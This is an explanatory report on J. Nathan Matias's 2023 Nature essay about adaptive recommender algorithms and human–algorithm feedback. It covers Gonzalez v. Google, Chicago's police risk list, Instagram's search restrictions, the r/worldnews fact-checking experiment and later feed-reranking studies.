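# J. Nathan Matias's essay "Humans and algorithms work together — so study them together"

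## What does the essay argue, and what prompted it?

"Humans and algorithms work together — so study them together" is a four-page commentary by J. Nathan Matias, a communication scholar at Cornell University. *Nature* published it in May 2023. The essay is about adaptive algorithms, software whose behaviour keeps changing in response to what people do, without an engineer rewriting it. Examples include search engines, video recommendations and social media feeds. Matias argues that scientists cannot yet reliably predict what such software will do among the people who use it. According to the essay's abstract, governing these algorithms will require new science on "collective human–algorithm behaviour", the patterns that people and adaptive algorithms produce together.

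This account of the essay is based on the abstract, a summary from the University of Auckland, and Matias's description in *Bridging Adaptive Algorithms and the Public Good*, a Human Centered podcast interview. It uses a 2022 review by Matias and Lucas Wright only for background.

Matias founded and leads the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, a research group independent of the technology industry. According to the Social Science Research Council's profile, *Nathan Matias*, the lab has tested ideas, such as ways to prevent harassment, with communities of tens of millions of people on Reddit, Wikipedia and Twitter. The essay appeared while he was a 2022–23 fellow at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, a post that the Siegel Endowment's *Nathan Matias* also lists. During the fellowship he helped start the Coalition for Independent Technology Research,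 a non-profit that defends researchers who study technology companies.

Matias had made the argument before the fellowship. *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops* (Matias and Wright, 2022) surveyed the problem for regulators, advocates and journalists. In the same year, Matias taught a Cornell project class, *Governing Human-Algorithm Behavior* (2022), to 25 undergraduates and five doctoral students. The new development in the spring of 2023 was a United States Supreme Court case that depended on the behaviour of one such algorithm, and Matias opened the essay with it.

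### How the software learns what to show

The algorithm in that case was a recommender, or aggregator, which uses past clicks, votes or views to choose or rank the items people see. Holmes (2023), *Liability for Algorithmic Recommendations*, a legal survey for the US Congress, opens with the example of TikTok. A first-time visitor gets a stream of videos that may seem random, and over time the stream narrows towards whatever that visitor tends to watch. Users provide some of a recommender's inputs deliberately, such as by entering a search term or following an account. The service infers others from a person's behaviour or from site-wide trends.

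On Human Centered, Matias described how a company sets up a system of this kind. Managers start with business priorities and turn them into metrics, numbers the company can track. A company may monitor thousands of metrics, but it picks a few for any one system, perhaps advertising revenue, new users or the share of users who stay. The software then tries different things and repeats whatever raises the chosen numbers.

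Computer scientists call the two parts of this process exploration and exploitation. Matias compares them to drilling for oil, where a company drills a certain number of wells to find the site that will yield the most, and then pumps there.

A toy version makes the mechanism plain. Suppose a video service has one metric, minutes watched, and its software keeps a running average for every video. On one showing in ten the software picks a video at random, which is exploration. On the other nine it picks the video with the highest average so far, which is exploitation. After each showing it updates the figure by a simple rule:

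new average = old average + (minutes just watched − old average) ÷ number of showings

If a video has averaged 4 minutes of viewing over nine showings, and a tenth viewer, who got it at random, watches for 14 minutes, the new average is 4 + (14 − 4) ÷ 10, or 5 minutes. If the leading video averaged 4.8 minutes, this one replaces it and is now shown nine times in ten. One viewer has changed what everybody else sees, without any change to the code. Commercial recommenders are far more complex and take account of who is watching, but they share this basic logic.

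The rule does not depend on a video's subject, so a cookery lesson and a recruitment film compete on the same terms. It also leaves out any harm the company has not chosen to measure, which Matias sees as the problem. Harm to mental health is harder to measure than clicks. Matias told the podcast's interviewer, John Markoff, that companies may not know how to measure the effects on society and may not be thinking about them at all.

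### Gonzalez v. Google

Nohemi Gonzalez was a 23-year-old American student spending the autumn of 2015 in Paris. On 13 November, three gunmen from the terrorist group ISIS fired into the café where she was eating with friends and killed her. ISIS claimed the day's attacks in a written statement and a YouTube video. Her father sued the following June. Other relatives later joined the suit, and Google, which owns YouTube, became the only remaining defendant. The family relied on the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets US nationals claim damages for injuries from international terrorism, including damages from those who aid and abet it.

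The Ninth Circuit's *Gonzalez v. Google* (2021), from the federal appeals court that first heard the family's appeal, describes their allegations. The family said that Google's software matched videos to users based on their viewing history, and that it had helped ISIS spread its message by recommending ISIS videos and helping users find related accounts. They also said that Google knew ISIS was on YouTube, removed some accounts but left others up, and shared advertising revenue with the group.

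The link between the recommendations and the killing was loose. According to the complaint, two of the twelve attackers had posted links to ISIS recruitment and jihadi videos on YouTube, and one of the café gunmen had appeared in such a video in 2014. Those allegations concern men who made or spread propaganda, while the allegation about recommendations concerned YouTube's users in general. The Auckland summary goes further and implicates YouTube's recommenders in radicalising the killers themselves. On the podcast, Matias stays closer to the complaint, saying the family alleged that the algorithms promoted ISIS videos in ways that made attacks more likely.

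Google's main defence was Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. It bars courts from treating the provider of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else supplied. If a user posts a libel, the injured person can sue the user but generally not the website. Holmes explains that the immunity applies when three conditions hold: the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from another party.

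The first condition was easy to meet, and the dispute was over the other two. ISIS made the videos, but YouTube's software determined who saw them. The family argued that a recommendation was Google's own doing. Google answered that all publishing involves arranging material, and that any arrangement implies the reader might like the material it features.

The Ninth Circuit sided with Google on this point in June 2021. It reasoned that Google kept its immunity because YouTube's algorithms did not treat ISIS's videos differently from anyone else's. Judge Marsha Berzon joined the ruling because precedent required her to, but wrote separately that choosing material for individual readers has never been part of traditional publishing. Judge Ronald Gould dissented in part.

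For the majority, an even-handed rule was enough to settle the legal question. But scientists can learn little from such a rule about what the system does among millions of users, some of whom are trying to recruit the others. A recommender can apply one rule to every video, as the toy version above does, and still send a lot of traffic to a few of them, because the outcome depends on who watches what.

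By taking the case, the Supreme Court agreed to interpret Section 230 for the first time in more than 25 years. The justices were open about their discomfort. Justice Elena Kagan said, "We really don't know about these things," according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Declines to Make It Easier to Sue Social Media Companies* (2023).

In May 2023, after the essay had gone to press, the Court left the question open. In a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, another family had made much the same claims about an ISIS attack in Istanbul. The justices held unanimously that those claims did not make the companies liable under the Anti-Terrorism Act. That ruling also disposed of most of the Gonzalez claims, so the Court declined to address Section 230, set aside the appeals court's ruling and returned the case. In July the Ninth Circuit sent it to the trial court (*Reynaldo Gonzalez v. Google LLC*,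 2023).

The Court therefore did not decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations, or whether YouTube's recommender had made anyone more dangerous. Holmes also concludes that legislators would not make platforms liable just by removing the immunity, because a plaintiff would still need a recognised legal ground to sue. When Holmes was writing in October 2023, no court had ruled that a platform could be liable for using algorithms to recommend content.

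### The two points of the essay

Matias told Markoff that the essay is mainly about the political and social implications of being unable to predict and manage adaptive algorithms, and about how researchers might fill that gap in the science.

He illustrated the first with the Gonzalez case. He said on Human Centered that if you ask computer scientists or social scientists whether YouTube could have changed its algorithms to anticipate or prevent such a tragedy, the answer is that "we don't really have the science to do that". That answer doesn't settle whether Google is to blame. Matias thinks the law has to find a way to identify who should take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and he reports that some people draw a comparison with car makers, who bear some responsibility for crashes caused by a car's design. But a court can call a step reasonable only if somebody knows that it works.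 Engineers can test a car's brakes, but according to Matias, the equivalent knowledge is missing for recommenders, and the two sides in the legal debate are so entrenched that they often don't discuss how to get it.

Matias and Wright had identified a similar difficulty for regulators a year earlier. The US Federal Trade Commission had announced in 2021 that it would consider using its powers over unfair or deceptive practices against companies with racially biased algorithms. Matias and Wright noted that deception may be hard to prove if an algorithm's makers cannot reliably predict what it will do.

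Matias thinks it is a mistake for companies to release adaptive systems widely with so few ways of testing them. Speaking to Markoff, he compared it to oil drilling in Kern County, California, which he had visited. People there learned to drill wells before they learned to prevent spills, and the ground at the site of one of the largest spills in American history is still black a century later. He also said that because companies cannot forecast or prevent problems, they monitor what users post and try to remove the worst of it before an algorithm can spread it. He expects this surveillance to grow if the science of these systems does not advance.

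The essay's examples go beyond terrorism. The Auckland summary includes the stock market crash of 2010, when algorithms worsened a mass sell-off that humans had begun; professional social networks that affected how people moved between jobs; and generative AI programs that learned to mimic racist hate speech. The abstract adds a positive example, "beneficial social movements". Matias writes that adaptive algorithms "have been linked" to these movements and to terrorist attacks, but does not say that they caused either.

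Some of the examples are easier to deal with than others, though. Matias and Wright note that stock-market regulators now use "circuit breakers", rules that slow or halt trading when prices show signs of a spiral. Regulators can use these rules without being able to predict the next crash, because everyone can see the prices and an authority can stop the market. There is no similar public number to watch when a recommender nudges people towards extremism or away from a job.

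### The research programme

Matias's second point is that scientists should respond by developing what the Auckland summary describes as a science of collective patterns of human–algorithm behaviour. The summary's first requirement for this science is that researchers break down the boundaries between disciplines. Matias explained on the podcast that this is necessary because disciplines ask different questions. A computer scientist will ask what the algorithm does with the material it receives, and a psychologist will ask how people react to what they see. Somebody also has to ask how institutions behave, since political actors and broadcasters with money shape the supply of material.

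Researchers would then classify the patterns, explain why they arise and forecast when to expect them. Classification gives people a shared name for a problem, so they can compare findings across platforms. Matias and Wright draw a related distinction between general knowledge, which holds across multiple situations and algorithms and can guide policy, and context-specific knowledge, which helps people spot and handle a problem in one place as it happens. They argue that governing these algorithms requires both.

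Matias and Wright acknowledge that some scholars, including Rob Kitchin, think it may be impossible to establish general truths about how to change an algorithm's behaviour. One difficulty they note is that the software and the people around it both keep changing. If these scholars are right, the programme would be limited to monitoring and quick response. That would still be useful, but it would give courts and legislatures much less guidance when they have to say in advance what a company should do. Matias described the work to Markoff as a ten-to-twenty-year project.

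The last part of the programme is to develop remedies with the communities that algorithms affect, to prevent problems. Their involvement is useful because a company, as Matias said on Human Centered, can see what happens inside its own system but not necessarily what happens in people's lives. For example, a log of clicks may record that somebody watched a video to the end, but not what they did next.

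## Why is studying the algorithm alone not enough?

An inspector with full access to a recommender's code could find out what the software counts and how it turns those counts into a ranking. The inspector still couldn't work out which items will reach the top, because that depends on what people do when they see them. Matias (2023), in *Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news*, describes this human–algorithm feedback as a cycle with at least four steps:

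1. Designers choose which kinds of human behaviour the software will measure, and how much each one counts.
2. The algorithm acts on those measurements, for instance by ranking news articles.
3. People respond to the ranking by reading, commenting, voting or scrolling past.
4. Their response changes what the algorithm does next.

Engineers can often describe the first step. Reddit, a site where users post links and vote on them, has published 12 lines of its ranking code, though they are incomplete and outdated. That code ranks posts by age and by upvotes minus downvotes. The second step is also fairly tractable because algorithms behave very predictably in the lab. Social scientists have made progress on the third. On one website that showed ratings to readers, researchers found that adding a single positive rating to an item raised its final rating by 25% on average.

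Matias considers the fourth step, the influence of humans on algorithms, the least understood. He writes that it "has puzzled both technologists and social scientists alike". Security researchers have studied how fake accounts manipulate rankings, but they treat the manipulation as a flaw to repair, and ordinary readers don't behave like fake accounts.

A well-meant change in what people do can also change how the algorithm behaves. Suppose a campaign persuades readers to challenge false news articles in the comments. If the algorithm counts comments as a sign of popularity, it may show the false articles to more people. Matias tested this possibility in an experiment on Reddit.

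### How a small lead grows

An invented example shows how much can depend on the fourth step. Two equally good posts have 11 and 10 votes, and the software puts the one with more votes on top. In each round, 100 people visit, of whom 80 see the top post and 20 see the other one. A tenth of those who see a post upvote it, so the top post gains 8 votes a round and the lower one gains 2. After ten rounds, the scores are 91 and 30.

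Now suppose the second post starts with 12 votes instead of 10. It takes the top place and ends on 92, while the first post ends on 31. With the same code, two extra votes at the start lead to 62 extra votes at the end.

If the software had shown each post to 50 visitors a round, the original scores would have ended at 61 and 60. A lower-ranked post can still overtake the one above it, but only if it is much better. When 20 visitors see the lower post and 80 see the higher one, the lower post starts to close the gap only if more than 40% of its viewers upvote it, four times the rate for the higher post.

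The rule favours neither post, so an inspector who read it would have no reason to object. To predict the winner, the inspector would need to know who arrives first and what they like. Real rankings are usually less lopsided. Reddit's code, for example, takes a post's age into account, so an early leader doesn't stay on top for ever.

### A judge and a mirror

Matias and Wright compare two kinds of software to a judge and a mirror. Facial recognition, credit scoring and software that advises courts on sentences are supposed to work like a judge, independently and impartially. A tester can check whether these systems' mistakes fall more heavily on one group than another. An adaptive algorithm is more like a mirror, because it reflects what people are already doing. Matias and Wright conclude that such algorithms "cannot be tested for bias".

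One of the essay's two main cases is from 2014, when Reddit users circulated stolen intimate photographs of the actor Jennifer Lawrence. As people clicked on and upvoted the pictures, Reddit's software showed them to more people, whose clicks raised the pictures' ranking further. Reddit made enough money from the episode to run its computer systems for a month. The software added to the photographs' spread but didn't create the demand for them, since celebrity gossip sites also published them.

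A test for equal treatment would have been useless here. Matias and Wright argue persuasively that society would be no better off if Reddit had spread stolen pictures of famous men just as widely. The wrong was in stealing and spreading the pictures, and an even-handed ranking could have done the same damage.

Their claim about testing goes too far, though, because an auditor can compare what different groups receive without deciding whether the software is a judge or a mirror. The same review cites research that found disparities in adaptive systems, including advertising markets that showed fewer job and housing opportunities to women and people of colour, and pricing software that charged people in non-white neighbourhoods higher fares. It also notes that researchers have used audit studies to look for discrimination since the 1970s.

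An audit cannot guarantee that its result will last. A system that passes in March may fail in June because its users have changed. An auditor also cannot tell from a disparity in the output whether it came from the code, the users or the two together.

### Chicago's police list

Matias and Wright's other main case is the Strategic Subjects List, which Chicago's police started using in 2012. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the department wanted to predict who would shoot somebody or be shot. The later versions scored this risk over the next 18 months for everyone police had arrested in the previous four years. By July 2018 the list covered 399,412 people.

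Matias and Wright call the list "a popularity ranking for policing". In their account, the software sent officers towards people who already had a lot of contact with the police, and the new contact moved those people up the list. For example, officers might watch a listed person more closely and make an arrest they would otherwise have missed, which would raise the person's next score. An arrest counted even if a court acquitted the person, because the models did not separate arrests from convictions.

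In *Predictions put into practice* (2016), Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood studied what happened when officers got the first version of the list in 2013. They compared the 426 people on it with similar people who were not. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects in unsolved cases.

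The department had meant the list to guide prevention, but gave district commanders little practical direction. In most districts, officers seem to have been told only to make more contact with the people listed. Nobody could have learned this from the formula, which in that version only counted a person's links, through shared arrests, to people who later became homicide victims.

The evidence that the list kept adapting is weaker. The Inspector General found that the department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so new arrests could not have changed them during that time. A slow cycle from one version to the next remains plausible, but the rapid spiral that Matias and Wright describe is harder to reconcile with these dates.

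Their opening example is also doubtful. They write that Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez, whom immigration agents seized at his Chicago home in 2017, had been on the Strategic Subjects List, but CBS News' *City Settles With Man Wrongly Placed In CPD Gang Database* traces the raid to a separate police database of alleged gang members. Injustice Watch's *Chicago police admits it cannot verify immigrant gang database* reports that officers stopped him near his home and recorded him as a member of one gang in 2015 and of its rival in 2016. People made this serious error, so it is not evidence about an adaptive algorithm.

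The list also made predictions about individuals, as a judge does, and outsiders could check its output for disparities. Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago's Disastrous "Crime Prediction" Experiment* cites a 2017 *Chicago Sun-Times* investigation, which found that 85% of the people with the highest score were African American. The Inspector General noted that the demographic make-up of everybody with a score matched that of arrests in the city, so the list did reflect police behaviour. The department shut the programme down in November 2019.

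### Six patterns of feedback

The word "bias" gave researchers and regulators a shared name for something they could measure. Matias and Wright want equally useful names for the effects of feedback and describe six patterns.

| Pattern | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | Personalised software makes a person's behaviour more consistent with their past | A phone keyboard learns someone's usual words and suggests them, so their writing becomes less creative |
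| Herding | Software steers people towards whatever is already popular | Clicks and votes push stolen photographs up Reddit's rankings |
| Suppressing | Software learns to hide opportunities from a group, or to hide the group's views | An advertising system shows women fewer job openings |
| Clustering | Software treats strangers who behave alike as a group and brings them together | Patients with the same illness find each other, and so do members of hate groups |
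| Dividing | Groups grow further apart, more hostile and less able to understand each other | Political opponents become more socially separate |
| Optimizing | Software that manages a market steers people to serve others' interests over their own | Uber's software nudges drivers to take fewer breaks |

Matias and Wright classify the Chicago list as herding because they think it could build on discrimination by many officers at once. They also classify the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests as herding. Social media rankings promoted the movement's hashtags, journalists paid more attention, more people joined the protests, and their posts fed the rankings again. The stolen photographs spread in a similar way, so identifying a pattern doesn't settle whether anybody should stop it. Suppression can also be useful, for example against false information meant to keep people of colour from voting.

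Matias and Wright name these patterns but say that nobody yet fully understands how they happen. The categories also differ in kind, since herding is a process that a researcher could watch on a single website, while dividing is an outcome with many possible causes. The review acknowledges that polarization and racial resentment in the United States are older than the algorithms.

### Instagram's search restrictions

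A company can know that a pattern exists without knowing how to stop it. In 2012, under pressure from advocacy groups, Instagram restricted searches for material that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. People promoting this material adapted to the restrictions and, according to Matias and Wright, became more popular.

They did it partly by respelling the banned tags. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), which summarizes research by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues, reports that posts under the new spellings discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

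Matias and Wright infer that activists had unknowingly pushed Instagram into making its service more harmful to young people. The comparison between the two sets of posts can't establish that by itself, because people who take the trouble to respell a banned tag may have been more unwell to begin with. But the restrictions clearly failed to keep the material out of reach of users, who were still looking for it after Instagram changed its software.

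Chancellor's suggestions focused more on the users. Instagram could let people search for the tags but show them links to organizations that offer help, or suggest recovery-related terms in the search box.

### Is general knowledge possible?

Instagram might have avoided the mistake if somebody had known in advance how people would react. Matias and Wright count Rob Kitchin among those who doubt that such general knowledge is possible, but his *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms* (2016) takes a milder position. Kitchin writes that a company such as Google or Facebook might be running dozens of versions of an algorithm at once, so researchers can't simply extrapolate from one encounter with one algorithm. They should compare several cases, or repeat an experiment with the same algorithm under different conditions.

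General knowledge is slow to reach this way, but still possible. Kitchin also argues that reading code closely can reveal how an algorithm works, but largely leaves out how it is used and the institutions around it. He argues that what software does in practice also depends on the data and people it works with.

Matias and Wright's reply relies on their distinction between general and context-specific knowledge. With context-specific knowledge, Instagram's staff could have learned of each new spelling as it appeared. With general knowledge, they might have foreseen the problem before they imposed the restrictions. Matias and Wright suggest that general knowledge could come from computer simulations, mathematical proofs and theories of human behaviour, though they don't show that any of these will produce it.

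Some findings will probably apply more widely than others. People seem very likely to try to get round a banned word on almost any platform, for example, but researchers have to study case by case how many succeed and whether the software then promotes their posts.

### Does feedback excuse the companies?

If users contribute to the cycle, a company might argue that they share the blame. Matias and Wright attribute this argument to Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs. On their reading, Clegg thinks Facebook is less responsible because its predictable algorithms respond to unpredictable humans, and he wants the company to police people rather than have anyone regulate the algorithms.

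Matias and Wright's paraphrase of *You and the Algorithm* (Clegg, 2021) goes further than the text. Clegg does reject the idea that users are "powerless victims". In the full article, which SmartCompany republished, he compares Facebook's feed to a dinner for which one partner buys the ingredients and the other cooks, and he adds that polarising material also circulates on messaging apps that don't rank anything. But he also says that Facebook's decision makers "set the parameters of the algorithms themselves", and he calls for new rules from democratically elected institutions.

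The messaging apps are good evidence that people can spread harmful material without a ranking algorithm, but Clegg's own article suggests that ranking still makes a large difference. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour posts from friends, family and groups, the time people spent on the site fell by 50 million hours a day. A company that can change behaviour on this scale is responsible for the measures it chooses, even if it doesn't control how each person reacts. It is harder to say whether the company should have foreseen a particular harm, as the family in *Gonzalez v. Google* believed.

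Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley’s Myth of the Empowered User* also criticizes Clegg's picture of the user for assuming that people are rational and can make informed decisions. Clegg partly concedes this when he writes that users have limited insight into why a post appears and what they could do about it. He still held much the same general view in September 2025, when he argued at an Intelligence Squared event that accusations of algorithmic polarization and manipulation were overblown.

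### The evidence on filter bubbles and rabbit holes

Clegg's 2021 article called the evidence for filter bubbles "thin at best". In common usage, a filter bubble forms when software shows people so much of what they already like that other views drop out. A rabbit hole is a trail of recommendations that leads to more and more extreme material. Researchers use many other definitions, which is one reason their results conflict, according to *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023).

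One proposal is to study three links: what people engage with affects what the recommender shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. The algorithm determines only the first link. The other two depend on psychology and on the rest of society, so a study of the software alone can't show that anyone has changed their mind.

The first link has solid support. Researchers have programmed bots to watch partisan or unhealthy weight-loss videos, and the bots tend to get more videos of the same kind. But bots behave more rigidly than people, so these tests can greatly overstate how much extreme material a real user would see.

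Evidence for the other links is weaker. Individual political adverts have small effects on how people vote, and people on average only modestly prefer material they agree with. One study found that visitors to sites with white supremacist content were twice as likely as Yahoo! News readers to visit the *New York Times* website in the same month. When Stray and colleagues wrote, they knew of no study that had followed real users of a recommender through all three links.

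Naijia Liu and colleagues have since tested more of the cycle in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025). They built a YouTube-like video site with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Some participants got politically balanced recommendations and others got slanted ones. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' policy views.

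That result is evidence against the idea that a short spell of one-sided recommendations will radicalise a typical viewer. It is weaker evidence against slower or rarer effects, which a brief experiment that averages over thousands of people could easily miss. Stray and colleagues suggest that recommenders may have little influence on most people but a large influence on a few, or that opinions may shift only after long exposure to the same themes.

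## Can people outside the companies study these feedback loops?

In the winter of 2016–17, Matias tried to change readers' behavior in order to change what Reddit's ranking algorithm promoted. Without access to the company's internal data, he worked with the volunteer moderators of r/worldnews, a Reddit community of more than 14 million people who share and discuss news from outside the United States.

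Readers often reported tabloid news sites for inaccurate, badly sourced or sensational stories, and the moderators drew up a list that included the *Daily Mail*, the *Sun* and the *New York Post*. About 22 articles a day came from such sites in the autumn of 2016. The moderators removed more than half, but this could take several hours, and in the meantime people read and discussed the articles.

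One remedy was to ask readers to check the facts. But dozens of community leaders, who discussed the study with Matias over several months, thought the extra comments might push a false story up the page.

### The experiment on r/worldnews

Matias used a program called CivilServant, which checked Reddit every minute for new links to the listed sites. It assigned each discussion at random to one of three groups:

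- In the control group, the program did nothing.
- In the fact-checking group, it posted a message at the top of the comments that encouraged readers to look for further evidence and share links to it.
- In the fact-checking and voting group, the message also encouraged readers to consider downvoting the article.

An ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology approved the study and waived the need for each reader's consent, so Matias also sought consent from the community.

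The analysis covers 1,104 discussions between 7 December 2016 and 15 February 2017, with 35,090 eligible comments in 869 of them. From 13 January, the program also recorded the community's top 300 posts every four minutes. Matias could therefore track the rank of 516 articles over their first seven hours.

Both messages made comments more likely to include a link to further evidence. Discussions of the listed sites drew 494 comments a day, and Matias estimates that the fact-checking message could lead 27 more of them to include a link. He did not assess the quality of the links.

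The fact-checking message also seemed to lower the articles' rank. The effect peaked a little over an hour after somebody posted the link, when articles with the message ranked 25 places lower on average than those without it. Reddit's first page tends to show fewer than ten articles, so a fall of that size could hide a prominent story from most readers. The message that also mentioned downvoting had no discernible effect on rank.

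### How strong is the result?

Before the experiment, Matias had filed a plan setting out his predictions and how he would test them. He predicted that the fact-checking message would raise the articles' rank, and that adding the request to downvote might dampen the rise. The planned test, which compared the highest rank each article reached in its first seven hours, showed no significant effect from either message.

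The 25-place fall comes from an exploratory analysis that Matias ran after the planned test. He thinks the planned test missed the effect because articles with messages sometimes competed in the same ranking, so the new analysis adjusted for the number of such articles. That correction is sensible, but trying a second analysis after the first finds nothing makes a chance finding more likely, so the planned test deserves more weight.

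The figure of 25 is also the largest of 105 estimates, one for each four-minute reading, so the effect was smaller for most of the seven hours. The estimates rise and fall smoothly, as a real effect probably would, because new articles start in similar positions and all eventually sink. But each reading follows the same articles as the one before it, so a chance difference could also look smooth.

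The request to downvote appeared to weaken the effect, but this difference between the two messages could be due to chance. Both messages lowered the articles' vote scores, which fits Reddit's published code. If votes were the whole explanation, the voting message should have lowered the articles' rank too. Perhaps it did, and 516 articles split among three groups were too few to show it.

The prediction also failed at an earlier step, because the messages did not bring more comments. Discussions averaged 61 comments in the control group, 22 with the voting message and 12 with the fact-checking message. Matias points out that the lower ranking may have caused this, since fewer people would have seen the articles.

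These averages make the fact-checking result less impressive. A discussion with 12 comments instead of 61 would contain more links in total only if the share of comments with links rose about fivefold. The estimate of 27 extra comments a day seems to assume that people comment as much as before. The message made each comment more likely to cite evidence, but may not have increased the amount of fact-checking.

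Reddit also changed the design of its ranking algorithm and the data the algorithm used soon after the experiment began on 27 November, so the analysis starts in December. The results therefore describe one community and one version of the software, almost ten years ago. Matias says the results cannot provide general guidance about other algorithms. They still show that an outsider can run a randomised test of how an algorithm responds to people, and that even a well-informed guess about the response can be wrong.

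### Changing the feed from the browser

Matias changed what people did and observed how the algorithm responded. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) instead changed the feed on X, formerly Twitter, and measured how people felt. They used a browser extension, a small program that runs in a web browser, like an ad blocker, so they did not need X's permission.

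An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), describes the method. When a participant opened X, the extension sent the incoming posts to the researchers' server. A language model screened them for political posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, or hostility to the other party. The server then reordered the feed and sent it back, which delayed the feed by about three seconds the first time it opened.

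The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days. For the next seven, some participants saw far fewer of the hostile posts, others saw more, and control groups kept their usual feeds. The 1,256 people who finished the study rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each change equals three or more years of the recent trend in American polarization. The uncertainty is large, since the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. But the researchers planned these comparisons in advance, which makes them better evidence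 than Matias's figure of 25 places.

The participants were all Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer and already saw a fair amount of politics there. The researchers measured the participants' feelings the day after the experiment, so the study cannot show whether the change lasted.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique for much longer. Their study of 9,386 people changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of five groups for up to six months and compared them with a group that kept the usual rankings. One of the new rankings added news from reliable sources, and another moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down. Across all five groups, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and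 Reddit, but slightly more on X.

Neither experiment shows what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. People would react to different posts, their reactions would feed back into the ranking, and politicians and other popular users might change what they write. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot estimate these wider effects, though they expect them to be positive. They may be right, but Matias and the r/worldnews moderators also had a reasonable expectation about feedback, and the experiment didn't support it.

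### What outsiders can see

Matias told Human Centered that his essay proposes inviting the public to log what they experience online. Their logs would show both what an algorithm is doing and how people are reacting. This is a form of citizen science, research in which the people affected help choose questions, collect data or test remedies.

The browser experiments show that such logging can work on a large scale. Over six months, the extension that Stray and colleagues used recorded 196 million items that participants saw, along with 84 million likes, shares and other reactions. But most people use social media mainly on their phones, where the researchers could not change the feeds.

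Outside researchers can do some studies using only what a platform displays. During his Stanford fellowship, Matias worked on forecasting online harassment from Reddit's visible rankings. He and his colleagues found a correlation between Reddit promoting a discussion and the rate of harassment. They were using it to build a model that could warn people before harassment began.

This correlation doesn't show that the ranking causes harassment. Promotion may bring in hostile strangers, or an angry argument may attract both votes and abuse. Moderators can use the forecast to decide when to be on duty in either case, but anyone who wants Reddit to change its algorithm would need to know which explanation is right. The model was still in development when Matias described the project in 2023, so the correlation is evidence that a warning system is possible but doesn't show that it works.

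Matias compares this kind of work to monitoring a river. The people who live beside it may be unable to stop the pollution, but they can test the water and warn each other.

### Do researchers need internal data?

Matias argues that researchers can do a great deal of useful work without seeing an algorithm's code or the company's data. He accepts that a full scientific picture will require a lot of internal information. But he says that companies' own engineers have that information and still lack what they need, because it leaves out people's lives.

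People outside the companies can test whether a message changes an article's rank, or whether a calmer feed changes how people feel. It is much harder for them to explain why. Matias could not see individual votes on Reddit, so he could not trace how readers' reactions to his message lowered the rankings. Piccardi and colleagues could not choose from all the posts on X, so when they wanted to show people more hostile posts, they had to use posts from other participants' feeds.

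Matias also argues that even if the US government required companies to be transparent, it would not have a tenth of the staff needed to investigate all the adaptive software in use, and countless companies would not comply. Methods that work without a company's cooperation would be valuable for that reason alone.

They would also help researchers who do get internal data to check it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, by Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), describes Social Science One, a programme through which Facebook shared data with academics. Researchers waited almost two years for the data. After they had produced several papers, the data turned out to be missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that Facebook left them out on purpose, but the researchers had no other data to compare with Facebook's.

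### Depending on the companies

Companies can also take data away. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closed its CrowdTangle research tool the following year. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

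Boutopoulou, who works for a British taskforce on access to platform data, gives an example of this problem. In August 2026, Meta agreed to new protections for American teenagers, including default time limits, as part of a settlement that still needs a court's approval. Somebody will have to find out whether the protections work, and outsiders now have less data for doing so.

Trust is another reason for independent research, which the companies under study neither fund nor control. Matias told Markoff that the public has become less comfortable with industry-funded research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that a company can influence a field without anyone behaving dishonestly, by funding researchers whose questions and methods already suit it and then not interfering in their work. Those researchers publish more, gain influence and review other people's work.

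They also found signs that disclosure is poor. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand recipients of its grants or fellowships, but a search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge Meta's funding. The numbers are not directly comparable, since some recipients may have published nothing from their funded work and others several papers.

Academics ran a large study of the 2020 US election with Meta. During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content on its platforms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to putting air filters on factories only while somebody measures the pollution. Meta may have had good reasons to act during an election, but the published research did not disclose the measures, so reviewers could not take them into account.

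Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject a complete separation between academics and companies, because collaboration can provide data that nobody else has and help good ideas reach real products. The line between independent and industry research is not always clear. Google's Jigsaw unit helped pay for two of the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested. Google did not own any of the three platforms in the study, so the work was independent of the platforms' owners but not of the technology industry.

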